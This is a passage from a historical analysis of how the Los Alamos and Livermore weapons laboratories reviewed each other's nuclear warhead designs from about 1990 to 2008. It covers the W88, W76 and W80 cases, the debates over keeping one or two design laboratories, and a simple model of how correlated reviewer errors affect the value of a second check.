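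The panel also described a more general problem with earlier safety studies, which had relied on two-dimensional models. Over the previous three years, faster computers had let designers simulate accidental detonations in three dimensions. The results showed that the older models were inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that some warheads in the stockpile carried a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation than experts had believed. The public version of the report does not name the warheads or the laboratory that made the calculations. A rival laboratory using the older models would probably have missed the danger too.

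The government considered redesigning the W88 to make it safer, and Energy Secretary James Watkins reportedly ordered a study of the cost and feasibility. When a British member of parliament asked about the study in June 1990, the minister replied only that it was an internal American matter, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament. The United States kept the W88. The Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the laboratories, later judged in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that most of the Drell panel's concerns had been resolved. However, the group defined "safe" as protected against an accidental nuclear explosion, and it acknowledged that fires or explosions could still scatter plutonium.

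By keeping the W88, officials accepted its risks, but they did not show that Livermore had misjudged them. A long record without accidents would not show this either. One government standard requires the chance of premature nuclear detonation to be below one in a million for a warhead in an accident, and the panel considered it physically impossible to confirm such figures for every contingency. No single test could settle whether the W88 was safe enough, whereas the next nuclear test could settle disagreements about the x-ray laser's power.

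### The cost of a false alarm

A rival reviewer can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm, and a false alarm may serve the rival's own interests. Livermore had lost the competition for the W88, and a finding that the winning design was unsafe could have given Livermore another chance. The Drell panel recommended that the laboratories compete to design warheads as safe as physically possible, which would have meant new work for both.

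Acting on Livermore's warning would have reduced the missile's capability, whether or not the warning was right. The panel estimated that switching to insensitive explosive would have meant modestly lower yields, a range perhaps 10 percent shorter, or seven warheads on a fully loaded missile instead of eight. A new design would also have added cost and delay. But if the danger was real, ignoring it could have led to an accident. If the chemical explosive in a typical warhead detonated, it could contaminate about 100 square kilometers and cost more than half a billion dollars to clean up. Even a reviewer who is often wrong could be worth having if some of the warnings prevent accidents like this.

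Officials sometimes had options between ignoring the warning and redesigning the weapon. The panel noted that the Navy could avoid a loading accident with warheads attached by loading the missile into the submarine first and attaching the warheads afterwards. A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 percent. A reviewer who is right about a danger may still recommend too drastic a remedy, particularly if the reviewer's laboratory would get the work.

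The panel wanted more review by rivals, despite this risk. It proposed a red team for every weapon in the stockpile or under development, with Los Alamos or Livermore chairing the review of the other's design. The team could take unresolved disputes as far as the secretaries of defense and energy. The designers would bear the burden of proving that a weapon was safe. The panel also wanted two "totally independent and competitive" design teams to analyze each proposed weapon before the government chose between them.

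To avoid conflicts of interest, the panel barred anyone who had helped develop a weapon from serving on its red team. It also criticized existing safety committees because their members often worked for the military service that was buying the weapon. But it proposed no similar restriction on reviewers from the laboratory that had lost the competition.

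## 1992 to 1996, the end of testing and the proposal to keep one design laboratory

### What the moratorium removed

The United States held its last nuclear test in September 1992 and stopped developing new warheads the same year. President Clinton extended the testing moratorium in 1993, and in August 1995 he announced he would seek a treaty banning nuclear tests of any size. The laboratories could no longer settle their disagreements by testing or compete to design new warheads.

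The National Academies committee later called a nuclear test "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'" of a design. If inspectors found a crack or corrosion in a stored warhead, designers could set off a nuclear test to learn whether it mattered and whether their repair worked. If the fault was bad enough, the laboratories could develop a new warhead, but after 1992 they could no longer do either.

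In *The Stockpile Stewardship and Management Program* (1995), the Department of Energy reported that nearly half of the weapons introduced since 1970 had needed nuclear tests after development to verify or fix a problem. Miller and his Livermore colleagues had put the share at a little over a third for designs deployed since 1958. The department's figure may be higher partly because it included tests that only checked whether there was a problem. The department expected the stockpile to shrink from more than 25 types of weapon to seven. Variety had protected the country against errors that both laboratories shared, such as the one about ageing. With fewer types, a similar error would affect a larger part of the arsenal.

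Designing new warheads had also kept designers in practice, and the department expected their skills to "atrophy" without that work. In the JASON report *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* (1994), Drell, Callan and colleagues counted only 29 designers of nuclear explosive packages at Livermore, down from 50 five years earlier, and 26 at Los Alamos.

After the competition ended, a Livermore scientist who found fault with a Los Alamos warhead could no longer expect Livermore to win the job of replacing it. This gave reviewers less reason to raise false alarms, but also less reason to look hard for real faults.

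### The Galvin task force

Several people in Washington thought the country now needed only one design laboratory. George Brown (1992), who chaired the House science committee, wrote to the Energy Department that the central question was what to do with the three weapons laboratories now that they had "fulfilled their primary mission." Brown wanted Livermore to become a civilian laboratory and Los Alamos to take over its weapons work, according to *Livermore National Laboratory* (1996) by Greg Mello of the Los Alamos Study Group. In 1994 the Congressional Budget Office suggested that closing Livermore was worth considering.

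In February 1994, Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, set up a task force on the future of the department's laboratories. She chose Robert Galvin, a former chief executive of Motorola, to lead it because she wanted someone with business experience. The task force reported a year later.

The task force argued that the government should match the size of the laboratories to what the military needed. The Defense Department planned to keep about 5,000 weapons and needed no new ones. The laboratories duplicated each other most in weapons design, and Livermore was responsible for only four of the eleven designs then in the stockpile. The task force therefore recommended moving Livermore's work on nuclear materials and its responsibility for warheads to Los Alamos, and believed this could be done in five years. The timing would depend on cost, the military's needs and progress toward a test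 ban.

Livermore would keep enough weapons expertise to work on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and to verify treaties. It would also keep reviewing Los Alamos's work for several years while the government developed other approaches to peer review. The task force accepted that an ageing stockpile would always need independent assessment, but it saw many ways to provide it and said that peer review by itself "does not justify the existence of two nuclear design laboratories."

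The conditions allowed the government to slow down, but the task force had settled on one design laboratory before anyone had shown that another form of review would work. It also supported building the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments, while acknowledging that the laser would strengthen weapons design at Livermore if built there.

The Los Angeles Times' *It's Not Just a Question of Welfare for Scientists*, an editorial on the report, agreed that the nation had a surplus of nuclear talent, but warned that a laboratory like Livermore would be hard to rebuild once the government had broken it up. Keeping a second laboratory was easier to reverse, because the government could close it later if it turned out to be unnecessary.

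### The decision to keep both laboratories

O'Leary was at first inclined to agree with Galvin. In April 1995 she told the Senate, in *FY 1996 Budget for Nation Security Program*, that she looked favorably on a careful phase-down of some of Livermore's weapons work. In September she announced the opposite decision.

The White House's *Federal Laboratory Reform* (1995) reported Clinton's conclusion that the "continued vitality" of all three weapons laboratories was essential under a test ban. The Energy and Defense departments had studied the question together after a broader review of federal laboratories that spring. Clinton's statement did not mention peer review, but O'Leary raised it with reporters. According to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995), she said the Defense Department, "our major customer," was not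 comfortable without "an independent review function apart from Los Alamos," which Livermore would provide.

Defense officials had held this view since at least 1994, when they said it would be crucial for several years to have two laboratories that could review each other's work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Aides See Perils in Stewardship of A-Arms*. An advisory panel to the University of California wanted to keep all three weapons laboratories for about ten years because, in the federal review's summary, the science of maintaining warheads without tests was "not yet well developed." The university managed both design laboratories, so its panel had a stake in the outcome.

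Galvin, the defense officials and the university's panel all wanted Livermore to review Los Alamos's work for some years, and none of them said the country would need two design laboratories forever. They disagreed mainly about whether to start moving Livermore's warhead work before the new methods had been shown to work.

Combining the two weapons programs would also have saved less than O'Leary had expected. According to Physics Today's *Clinton Directive Gives Nuclear Labs New Lease on Life as Stockpile*, she found that it would save just under $50 million a year, about 1.4 percent of the $3.5 billion she had requested for weapons work in 1996. The saving was presumably small because Los Alamos would have had to do much of the work that Livermore gave up. O'Leary called keeping all three laboratories "the price we pay to forswear nuclear testing."

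Her estimate probably understates what it cost to keep Livermore as a strong design laboratory. The government's plans for Livermore included a major supercomputing program and the National Ignition Facility, a laser that Mello said would cost about $1.2 billion to design and build. But Galvin's task force had supported the laser too, so its cost can't all be attributed to the decision to keep two laboratories.

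The laboratory directors also had influence. Clinton said he could seek a complete test ban because O'Leary and the directors had assured him that they could maintain the arsenal without tests. Because he needed those assurances, he had a political reason to keep the directors' laboratories open, whatever the merits of peer review. In his 1995 testimony to Congress, Livermore's director, Bruce Tarter, welcomed the larger role in fighting proliferation that Galvin had proposed and supported new investment in tools for assessing the stockpile (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Stemming the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and Other Weapons of Mass Destruction*). According to International Information Programs, a US government information service, Tarter later said that after inspectors found a defect, scientists studied the old test data, ran experiments and simulations, and then "we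 get a second opinion."

The JASON advisers gave the test ban important support but said little about the number of laboratories. In *Nuclear Testing* (1995), Drell, Cornwall and colleagues concluded that the country could have high confidence in the weapons it planned to keep. They found that past problems requiring nuclear tests had come mainly from incomplete or inadequate design work, and that the laboratories had since corrected them. In their conclusions, they assumed there would be three laboratories and did not discuss whether one design laboratory should review the other. Someone who wanted to close Livermore could argue that old, corrected designs needed less review, while a supporter could reply that a second group of designers might notice inadequate design work.

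The decision drew criticism in Congress. Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican on the House science committee, complained that O'Leary had let her department evaluate its own programs. The committee's chairman, Robert Walker, thought the decision had more to do with politics than with science or defense. Galvin was calmer and called it "a judgment call."

### Mello's case against mutual review

In April 1996, seven months after Clinton's decision, Mello went further than Galvin's task force, which thought that peer review was necessary but that Livermore need not provide it permanently. He thought the existing reviews were worth little because they were more about "the mutual protection of programs and funding" than about objective criticism. He wanted Los Alamos to take over Livermore's remaining weapons work within three or four years, and wanted the government to shrink Los Alamos too.

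The charge that the laboratories protect each other is plausible for some questions. In a 1996 article about its new mission, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described the program for maintaining the stockpile without tests as the product of close collaboration between the department and scientists from all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore both depended on that program for money, so neither had much reason to argue that it was too large. Mello quoted a Los Alamos weapons manager who had told the *Denver Post*, "We have to scare the politicians into doing the right thing."

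But that remark is evidence about lobbying, and doesn't show that Livermore's scientists went easy on a Los Alamos calculation. In the 1980s, Los Alamos had challenged the x-ray laser, a project important to Livermore's budget. The laboratories were competing for new work then, though, and after 1992 they had less to gain by embarrassing each other. Each also knew that the other would review its warheads in turn. Mutual review was therefore a poor way to decide how much the government should spend on the laboratories, even if it could still find a mistake in a particular warhead.

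Mello's other objection was that the laboratories had made several serious design errors, which "destroy confidence in the two-lab peer review system." The known cases don't support this, because in most of them a laboratory's own reviewers missed the error, rather than reviewers from the other laboratory. The ageing mistake that both laboratories made is better evidence for his objection.

Livermore's 1996 article, by contrast, overstated the past role of review between the laboratories. It said such review had helped make up for gaps in knowledge throughout the history of the weapons program, although it had been rare before 1992. In the mid-1990s, then, neither side could cite a long record of regular mutual review as evidence that it worked or failed.

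Mello also doubted that reviewers would find much. The nuclear explosive package contained only about 5 percent of a weapon's parts and caused a very small share of the problems that inspectors found. If the country rebuilt proven designs, as Kidder had recommended, it would need fewer designers and less review. The JASON advisers gave this view some support when they warned against "improvements" that might make a weapon less reliable. But the Energy Department had sided with Miller on whether exact copies were possible, and added that newer safety rules prohibited some old manufacturing methods. The value of a second laboratory therefore depended partly on how much the warheads would change.

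Mello later took a milder position. In comments written in 2014, Mello called peer review "good" but still objected to excessive duplication.

### Could other reviewers have replaced Livermore?

Under Galvin's plan, Livermore would have reviewed warheads but not been responsible for any. One advantage is that its scientists would not have had to worry about how Los Alamos might treat a Livermore warhead in the next review. They would also have kept some of their skills by working on foreign weapons. Drell, Callan and colleagues thought the groups doing intelligence and nonproliferation work were likely to be the only ones at either laboratory still studying new weapon designs.

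However, that work included the simpler weapons that a new nuclear state might build, which are poor practice for judging a compact American warhead after decades in storage. Livermore would also have lost the routine inspection and repair of its own warheads. It had already lost about two-fifths of its designers in five years, and it would have had to recruit young scientists to check other people's work on weapons that nobody planned to replace. Los Alamos also had trouble recruiting, but its staff would still have had warheads to look after. Without warheads, Livermore could probably have provided good reviews for several years, as Galvin proposed, but it is much less likely that it could have done so for several decades.

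Retired designers could have helped during those first years. They had test experience, and those from Livermore had learned different methods from designers at Los Alamos. But their number was limited. Many of Livermore's most experienced people had already left by 1996, and the laboratory expected more to retire within ten years. It was recording classified interviews in which they explained how they had made important design decisions. A panel of retired designers could question a Los Alamos calculation, but to repeat it they would have needed secure computers, up-to-date codes and a staff to run them, which would have meant rebuilding part of Livermore.

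Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment had working designers and a director who did not answer to the Energy Department. But it had its own warheads to look after, and the United States could not order it to keep enough staff for American reviews. Britain had also held its tests in Nevada, so the American moratorium ended British testing too. The National Academies committee later listed the British among the outside participants in reviews, but taking part in a review is a much smaller job than assessing every Los Alamos warhead.

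Independent scientists were other possible reviewers, but Mello questioned their independence too. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers* (1995), Mello noted that Sidney Drell, who chaired the JASON studies, worked at a Stanford accelerator center that received about $180 million a year from the Energy Department. Mello also complained that the department had not asked JASON which parts of the new program were necessary. In any case, most outside scientists were advisers rather than peers.

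The most practical substitute for a separate laboratory was a second team at Los Alamos. It could have had its own codes and budget and reported directly to Washington. It would have had easy access to the weapon data and might have cost less. But both teams would have hired from the same small group of people, and staff would probably have moved between them. Unless Washington protected the second team, the Los Alamos director could also have controlled its members' careers. Roy Woodruff's experience with the x-ray laser at Livermore showed how much this control could matter.

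Livermore had the same manager and funder as Los Alamos, so it was not completely independent either. But it had its own director and designers and decades of different technical habits, which would have been hard to create at a single site. If O'Leary's estimate was roughly right, keeping them was a reasonable use of $50 million a year while the new methods were unproven.

Livermore stayed open, but the laboratories' arrangements for reviewing each other were still taking shape in 1995, when Clinton ordered a yearly assessment of the stockpile. Livermore had begun refurbishing its W87 warhead in September 1994, and by 1996 it had sent information about the new design options to Los Alamos for an independent technical review.

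## 1996 to 2005, a second independent calculation in place of a test

In March 1995 the Energy Department certified to the military how large an explosion each warhead would produce. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Research and Development under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Cochran and McKinzie, 1998), a paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council, quotes the department's description of its method. For each weapon, the same laboratory staff who had designed and tested it reviewed the new data. With nuclear testing over, the department was reconsidering that method and was also trying a much more demanding one, in which Los Alamos and Livermore each reassessed the same warhead from beginning to end.

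### Two teams reassess the W76

The W76, a Los Alamos warhead for the Navy's submarine missiles, entered the stockpile in 1978. Designers at the time generally planned for a service life of at least 20 years, and by the mid-1990s the government expected to keep some warheads longer. A 1997 Defense Department report described dual revalidation as a joint process with the Energy Department for recertifying that such warheads met their safety, performance and reliability requirements, both in normal conditions and under enemy attack. The W76 was the first warhead to go through the process.

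One team came from Los Alamos and Sandia's main site in Albuquerque, and the other from Livermore and Sandia's California branch. According to the National Academies committee, each team had to examine the warhead's design, test history and years of inspection results, and then judge whether it could still work. Livermore's scientists therefore had to reach their own conclusion about a weapon they had not designed, rather than just read a Los Alamos report and ask questions about it.

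The work included non-nuclear explosive experiments and tests of the warhead's vulnerability. The teams also ran three-dimensional computer models and compared the output with data from the W76's original development. The Navy and its contractors worked on the re-entry body, the shell that protects the warhead as it descends through the atmosphere. Staff recovered old test data that might otherwise have been lost, and the Defense Department posted two officers to each design laboratory to take part and learn.

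The teams were only partly independent. Sandia's two groups worked separately on the warhead as a whole, but both relied mainly on the same specialists in Albuquerque for its components. The physicists also had to use the same records of nuclear tests, since nobody could run new ones. During the x-ray laser dispute, Los Alamos had exposed a faulty instrument by measuring again in a different way, which neither team could do here. If an instrument had given the W76's designers wrong readings in the 1970s, both teams would have relied on them.

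Dual revalidation helped identify which parts of the W76 needed changes when the government refurbished it, although the Navy strongly influenced the final list. It also gave the laboratories a model for planning later refurbishments. The National Academies committee called it the first intensive peer review of a weapon since the end of testing, but its account mentions no fault that one team found and the other missed. The project shows that a rival laboratory could carry out a complete second assessment, but it is much weaker evidence that the rival noticed things the designers had missed.

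### Why lighter reviews took its place

In 1998 Congress created a panel to examine whether the country could keep confidence in its warheads without testing. John Foster, a former Livermore director who had served on the Drell panel, chaired it. Its other members included Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, and James Schlesinger, who had been secretary of both defense and energy. George Miller, who had argued against a test ban in 1987, was one of its advisers.

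The panel liked dual revalidation but thought it far too slow. Agnew, Foster and colleagues (1999) wrote in *FY 1999 Report* that the laboratories had spent about three and a half years on the W76 (the National Academies committee later gave a figure of two years). At that rate, they wrote, the laboratories would need more than 30 years to get through the whole stockpile. By then the conclusions about the W76 would be older than the service life its designers had originally planned.

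It also took time from the laboratories' few remaining experienced designers, who were needed to investigate faults, plan refurbishments and train their successors. The panel was impatient with outside reviews in general, and wanted the Energy Department to require a justification for every oversight activity.

The proposed alternative was baselining, in which a laboratory builds a computer model that reproduces a weapon's past test results. Agnew and colleagues thought this was too limited and wrote that it "lacks true peer review." They had good reason to worry, because the weapons codes contained tens of thousands of equations and numbers, some from reliable experiments and some from "a rough guess." Designers can often adjust such a model until it matches the old tests, but the match doesn't prove that the guesses are right. A second team with different guesses might match the tests equally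 well but predict something different for an aged warhead, which would at least reveal the problem.

The panel wanted to keep dual revalidation in a faster form, but the government did not continue it. In November 1999, the month of the panel's report, a Department of Energy review of the program listed baselining as part of the regular work on the stockpile. People in the program found smaller, less formal reviews less cumbersome, so these replaced the two full teams. Under government rules from 2000 and 2004, reviewers from the other design laboratory joined each life-extension program while its designers were still comparing options. The reviewers and designers then worked out a schedule of reviews together. Since 2008, independent assessment teams have examined selected questions about the other laboratory's warheads every year.

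These reviews were narrower than dual revalidation. A team that reassesses an entire warhead may find a fault nobody suspected, while a narrower review depends on someone choosing the right questions. But a program that spends more than three years on one warhead delays the review of all the others. Replacing dual revalidation was probably sensible, provided that the smaller reviews were frequent and the reviewers could choose some of the questions.

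### Livermore takes over the W80

In 2001 the government tried a different way of getting a second opinion by assigning Livermore to refurbish the nuclear explosive package of the W80, a cruise missile warhead that Los Alamos had designed. According to the National Academies committee, this was the first time a laboratory had taken over the continuing evaluation of a weapon it had not designed.

The move also spread the work between the two laboratories. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) lists three warhead types then being refurbished, the B61, the W76 and the W80, and Los Alamos had originally designed all three. By 2005 Livermore had full responsibility for the W80. Los Alamos was then responsible for five of the nine entries in GAO's table of the stockpile, and Livermore for four.

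Livermore had no stake in defending the original W80 design, but it had to understand the weapon before changing it. Its scientists therefore reviewed the design thoroughly and built their own model of its test history. That history presumably included the failed cold test, which designers in 1987 still could not reproduce from first principles.

Los Alamos then reviewed Livermore's work several times. Its scientists knew the design better than the people they were reviewing, an advantage few reviewers have. They could explain to Livermore why the original designers had made an odd choice, and notice if a replacement part would defeat the purpose of that choice. However, they were poorly placed to judge complaints about the original design, because they would be defending their own laboratory's record.

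The transfer also changed Livermore's incentives. Livermore already had the work, so it could not win the warhead from Los Alamos by raising a false alarm, as it could have with the W88. An alarm might still have justified a larger and more expensive refurbishment. But Livermore's director would have to vouch for the warhead every year, which gave the lab a strong reason to look for inherited faults at the start.

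This advantage fades with time. After a few years, Livermore's scientists were responsible for their own model and decisions about the W80, much as Los Alamos's had been. Sandia Lab News (2019) reported that Livermore was still developing the nuclear components for the latest version, the W80-4.

### How two laboratories can disagree about the same margin

In 2001, the laboratories also began making the comparison of margin and uncertainty a common method for judging warheads. The heads of their weapons programs described it in a joint paper in 2003. Experts draw up a watch list of the things that matter most to whether a warhead works. For each one, they decide what counts as acceptable and what counts as failure, then estimate the margin and the uncertainty. GAO compared this with checking a gasoline engine, where the list would include the valves, spark plugs and ignition of the fuel.

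The 2003 paper asked for a margin that "significantly" exceeded the uncertainty for every item, but didn't define the word. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose both laboratories agree on a margin of 10 for one item, but one puts the uncertainty at 4 and the other at 8. The ratios of margin to uncertainty are then 2.5 and 1.25. Neither laboratory predicts a failure, but at a ratio of 1.25, an uncertainty only a quarter larger would use up the whole margin.

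The laboratories therefore have to find out why they differ. If they simply took the average uncertainty, 6, they would get a ratio of about 1.7, which looks respectable but answers nothing. One laboratory may have used better data, or left out something important. The difference could also come entirely from arithmetic. Suppose both laboratories have found the same four sources of error, each with a size of 2. If all four could push the result in the same direction, a cautious analyst would add them and get 8. If the errors are independent, they tend partly to cancel, and the standard calculation gives a total of 4:

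√(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4

The two laboratories would then report ratios of 1.25 and 2.5 from the same evidence. To resolve the difference, they would have to work out whether the four errors are independent, and running the same simulation again would not help.

GAO found that Los Alamos and Livermore calculated and combined uncertainties differently. For the W80, Livermore officials looked for specific ways the warhead could fail and showed the auditors a single ratio for one of the most important. They were comfortable giving a single ratio because they thought their weapons had plenty of margin, but they acknowledged that the scientific support for how they combined uncertainties was limited. For the W76, Los Alamos officials divided the explosion into stages and asked what had to be true at each one. They preferred not to give a single ratio, partly because it might lead the Defense Department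 to think the method was more rigorous than it was.

A number such as 2.5 can look more exact than the judgments behind it, but without a number, people outside the laboratory can't easily tell how close a warhead is to failing. Two groups of scientific advisers found the method unfinished. In 2004 an NNSA advisory council said it had seen no way, even in principle, to combine all the margins and uncertainties into an overall probability that a warhead would work. The laboratories replied that they did not try to calculate one, and that they checked each item separately. A 2005 JASON review reported that some laboratory staff considered expert judgment an essential part of the method, while others did not.

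NNSA officials defended the differences between the laboratories, telling GAO that complementary approaches were part of the reason for having two design laboratories and that a result is more believable when different methods lead to it. GAO wanted the laboratories to write down an agreed description of the method and reconcile their differences where necessary. NNSA answered that the laboratories already had a "common enough" understanding.

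Each side was right about part of the problem. The laboratories gain from using different codes and physics models. They gain much less from defining "uncertainty" differently, because nobody can then tell whether their ratios differ because they assess the warhead differently or only because their definitions differ. Los Alamos and Livermore could have agreed on what the ratio meant and still calculated it separately.

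### What might be missing from the list

However carefully the laboratories calculate the margin and uncertainty for each failure on the watch list, they have no figures for a failure that nobody has listed. The NNSA advisory council had also warned that the method was valid only if the experts identified every critical way a warhead could fail.

Foster's panel had worried about the same weakness. In its final report, *Expectations for the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Stewardship Program* (2002), the panel called the system for assessing warheads "too complacent." It said that when someone raised a possible failure, people too often found reasons why they should not or could not investigate. In 1999 the panel had reminded the laboratories that a successful certification was an accurate one, even if it was unfavorable.

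The panel proposed two kinds of challenge, using the B61 bomb as its example. Los Alamos, which was responsible for the bomb, would form a red team from its own staff and anyone else it chose, such as retired designers. The team would see all the information about the weapon and ask "what might fail in the stockpile?" Livermore would review the work separately. The people refurbishing the B61 would have to answer both groups. The red team's findings would go to the director of Los Alamos, and Livermore's would go to both directors.

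Los Alamos staff and retired designers would have known where the bomb's awkward compromises were, while Livermore could have brought different models. The panel also wanted the laboratories to compare alternatives, such as replacing a doubtful warhead with another that had passed nuclear tests. It considered this competition of ideas the main reason for keeping two design laboratories. The red teams that Congress required from 2003 had members from all three laboratories, which partly merged the two groups the panel had wanted to keep apart.

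The panel favored more work for the laboratories. Its chairman and Agnew had each run one of them, and it also called for work on new warhead designs and faster preparations to resume nuclear testing. But its complaint about complacency also applied to the laboratories, and its criticism of dual revalidation shows that it did not support every review regardless of cost.

### When a second check helps

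The panel assumed that a second group of reviewers would find faults the first had missed. How often this happens depends on whether the two groups tend to miss the same things, and a simple formula shows how much difference that makes. Suppose each reviewer misses a fault with probability q, and the correlation between their misses is r. At r = 0, knowing that one reviewer missed a fault says nothing about whether the other did. At r = 1, they always miss the same faults. The probability that both miss a fault is:

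P(both miss) = q² + r·q(1 − q)

The first term, q², is the chance that two independent reviewers both miss it. The second term is the price of shared error. It comes from the covariance of the two misses, which measures how much more often they happen together than they would by chance. If each reviewer misses 20 percent of faults, so that q = 0.2, the results are:

| Correlation, r | Both reviewers miss the fault | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
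|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, but the second reviewer goes from extremely useful in the first row to useless in the last. At a correlation of 0.5, halving each reviewer's miss rate to 10 percent would reduce the share of faults that both miss from 12 percent to 5.5 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 instead would reduce it to 5.6 percent. A reviewer who thinks differently can therefore be a better choice than one who is somewhat more accurate but has the same training as the designer.

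Teams that share no data and never talk to each other can still miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all faults are so obvious that everyone finds them, and each reviewer misses 40 percent of the rest. Each reviewer again misses 20 percent overall. If the two work separately, both miss 16 percent of the hard faults, which is 8 percent of all faults. That is twice the 4 percent we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

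No one has published a figure for the correlation between errors at Los Alamos and Livermore. Calculating it would require a long list of known faults and a record of which laboratories missed each one. The correlation must also vary with the kind of fault. In the testing years, both laboratories misjudged how ageing would affect their warheads, so for that problem the correlation was close to 1. It was probably lower for a mistake in one laboratory's code. Dual revalidation reduced the correlation by using separate teams and models, but it could do little about errors in the shared test records.

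The formula also leaves out false alarms, which become more common when more people can raise one. Someone then has to decide whether the alarm is real, and after 1992 nobody could use a nuclear test to do that.

### Former designers question the W76

A dispute about the W76 became public in 2004 and 2005, less than a decade after two teams had begun to reassess the warhead. Former designers from Los Alamos, which had designed the W76, doubted that it would work as intended. NNSA was preparing to refurbish it for decades of further service.

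Dual revalidation had already covered this question in general terms. Both teams had to decide whether the W76 could meet its military requirements, which include its yield. They had examined the design and the test history that the critics would have known from their careers. If the warhead had a basic weakness, its original designers must have missed or underestimated it, and so must the Los Alamos team of the 1990s and the Livermore team.

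By the reasoning above, that would be very unlikely if their judgments were independent, and much more likely if they all trusted the same old data. The teams also did their work before the laboratories developed their common method for comparing margin and uncertainty. The National Academies committee described what the teams examined, but not what they concluded about the warhead's margins. Dual revalidation is therefore a reason to doubt the critics, but the public record does not show that it resolved their objections.

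Los Alamos was still working on the answer during the dispute. One of NNSA's goals for fiscal year 2005 was to predict the performance of part of the W76's nuclear explosive package and identify the main sources of uncertainty. The laboratory was to quantify these sources "where possible," or work out what a plan for doing so would require. Los Alamos officials told GAO, which conducted its audit from August 2004 to December 2005, that they were only beginning to quantify the W76's margins and uncertainties. NNSA had reported that the laboratory had completed 75 percent of the work on the logic for certifying the warhead, but its officials could not show how they had measured this.

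The critics had some of the qualities of a good reviewer. They had designed nuclear weapons, and because they no longer worked at Los Alamos, its director could not damage their careers, as Roy Woodruff believed had happened to him at Livermore. If anything, their old loyalties would have given them a reason to defend the warhead. But they had learned to design weapons at the same laboratory as the W76's designers, and former employees don't necessarily see the latest classified experiments and calculations. They also could not publish the details outside physicists would have needed to judge their case.

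Livermore had studied the whole W76 warhead, yet the public challenge to it came from people who had worked at Los Alamos. This doesn't fit the simple expectation that a rival will notice what the designer's own laboratory overlooks. Livermore may have looked closely and found the warhead sound, or it may have raised concerns in secret, and the dispute alone isn't enough to determine which.

In the 1980s the government could have tested a W76 in Nevada, and a low yield would have proved the critics right. Now it had to rely on the laboratories' calculations and non-nuclear experiments, and it went ahead with the refurbishment. NNSA began producing the refurbished warhead, the W76-1, in September 2008, according to ExecutiveGov's *NNSA Completes Navy W76-1 Nuclear Warhead Modernization Effort*. A year later the directors of Sandia and Los Alamos signed the final development report (Sandia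 Lab News, 2009), and the Los Alamos director, Michael Anastasio, also signed a letter certifying the yield. NNSA had finished the refurbishment by January 2019. Sandia's engineers had fitted their new components to the old nuclear explosive package, so any basic weakness in its design would probably have remained.

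## 2005 to 2008, rival designers criticize each other in front of the customer

While former designers were arguing about the W76, Congress began funding a warhead to replace some of the W76s on the Navy's submarines. It gave NNSA $9 million for fiscal year 2005 to start the Reliable Replacement Warhead program, though the agency had not requested the money. Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design the warhead, and each had to criticize the other's design in front of officials who would help choose between them.

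### A heavier warhead with more margin

During the Cold War, designers tried to get the highest possible yield from each pound of warhead, which left some weapons with little margin. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* quotes Linton Brooks, then head of NNSA, as saying that designers had built them "very close to performance cliffs." NNSA worried that small changes from repeated refurbishment would gradually reduce confidence in these weapons. Missiles now carried fewer warheads, so each warhead could be heavier. Designers could use the extra weight for larger margins, less hazardous materials, easier manufacture and better protection against unauthorized use.

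The new warhead had to match the W76's yield but could weigh as much as the larger W88. The laboratories had to be able to certify it without a nuclear test, and Congress wanted the design to stay within limits that past tests had validated. Altogether, Congress set dozens of goals for the program.

Barry Hannah, who chaired the group of officials overseeing the competition, thought the refurbished W76 met the Navy's needs without a new warhead. He also said that extra safety and security features mattered less to the Navy than to other services, because Marines guard its warheads ashore and the rest are at sea.

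### Two teams and one large meeting

The Defense Department asked for a competition rather than a joint design. The competition began in May 2005, and each laboratory worked with the same branch of Sandia as it had in dual revalidation. Hannah's group included people from NNSA, the laboratories, the Navy, the Air Force, Strategic Command and the missile's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. It reported to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy departments, which would choose the winner.

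Each laboratory had about 20 people on its core team and a few hundred more working part time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rival U.S. Labs in Arms Race to Build Safer Nuclear Bomb*. In March 2006 the teams submitted proposals of more than 1,000 pages each. Joseph Martz, who led the Los Alamos team, said, "Ours is better without a doubt." Bruce Goodwin, who ran Livermore's weapons program, thought his laboratory had "done the better job." To impress visiting officials, Los Alamos let them walk around inside a virtual-reality image of its design, and Livermore gave them physical models to hold.

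The teams then exchanged designs. According to the National Academies committee, each team critically reviewed the other's design in a large meeting with its own managers, the other team, and staff from NNSA and the Defense Department. The reviewers found substantive improvements to both designs. But the committee wrote that holding the review in front of this audience, fairly early in the process, had caused "deep-seated negative feelings" at both laboratories and a mistrust of NNSA that still existed in 2015.

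The National Academies committee knew that the teams had criticized each other, because its own report describes the meeting. Yet its formal conclusion seems to contradict this account. The committee concluded that experts from the two laboratories had no opportunity to "critique one another's ideas through interlaboratory peer review", or to answer criticism "at the science and engineering level", before they formally presented their final designs to NNSA and the potential users.

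The two statements are consistent if the committee did not count the meeting as proper peer review. The people criticizing each design were peers, but the laboratories had no exchange among scientists in which the designers could check a criticism, correct a mistake or show that the reviewer was wrong before the customer heard the criticism.

The designers did have time to respond before the final choice. Levine (2006), in *Dazed and Confused by RRW Part 4*, reported that the laboratories reviewed the designs in May 2006 and that by August the teams were revising them, using suggestions from the peer reviews and from the officials overseeing the competition. The council did not pick a winner until 2007. So the problem was probably that officials could hear a rival's objections before the designers had worked out their answers.

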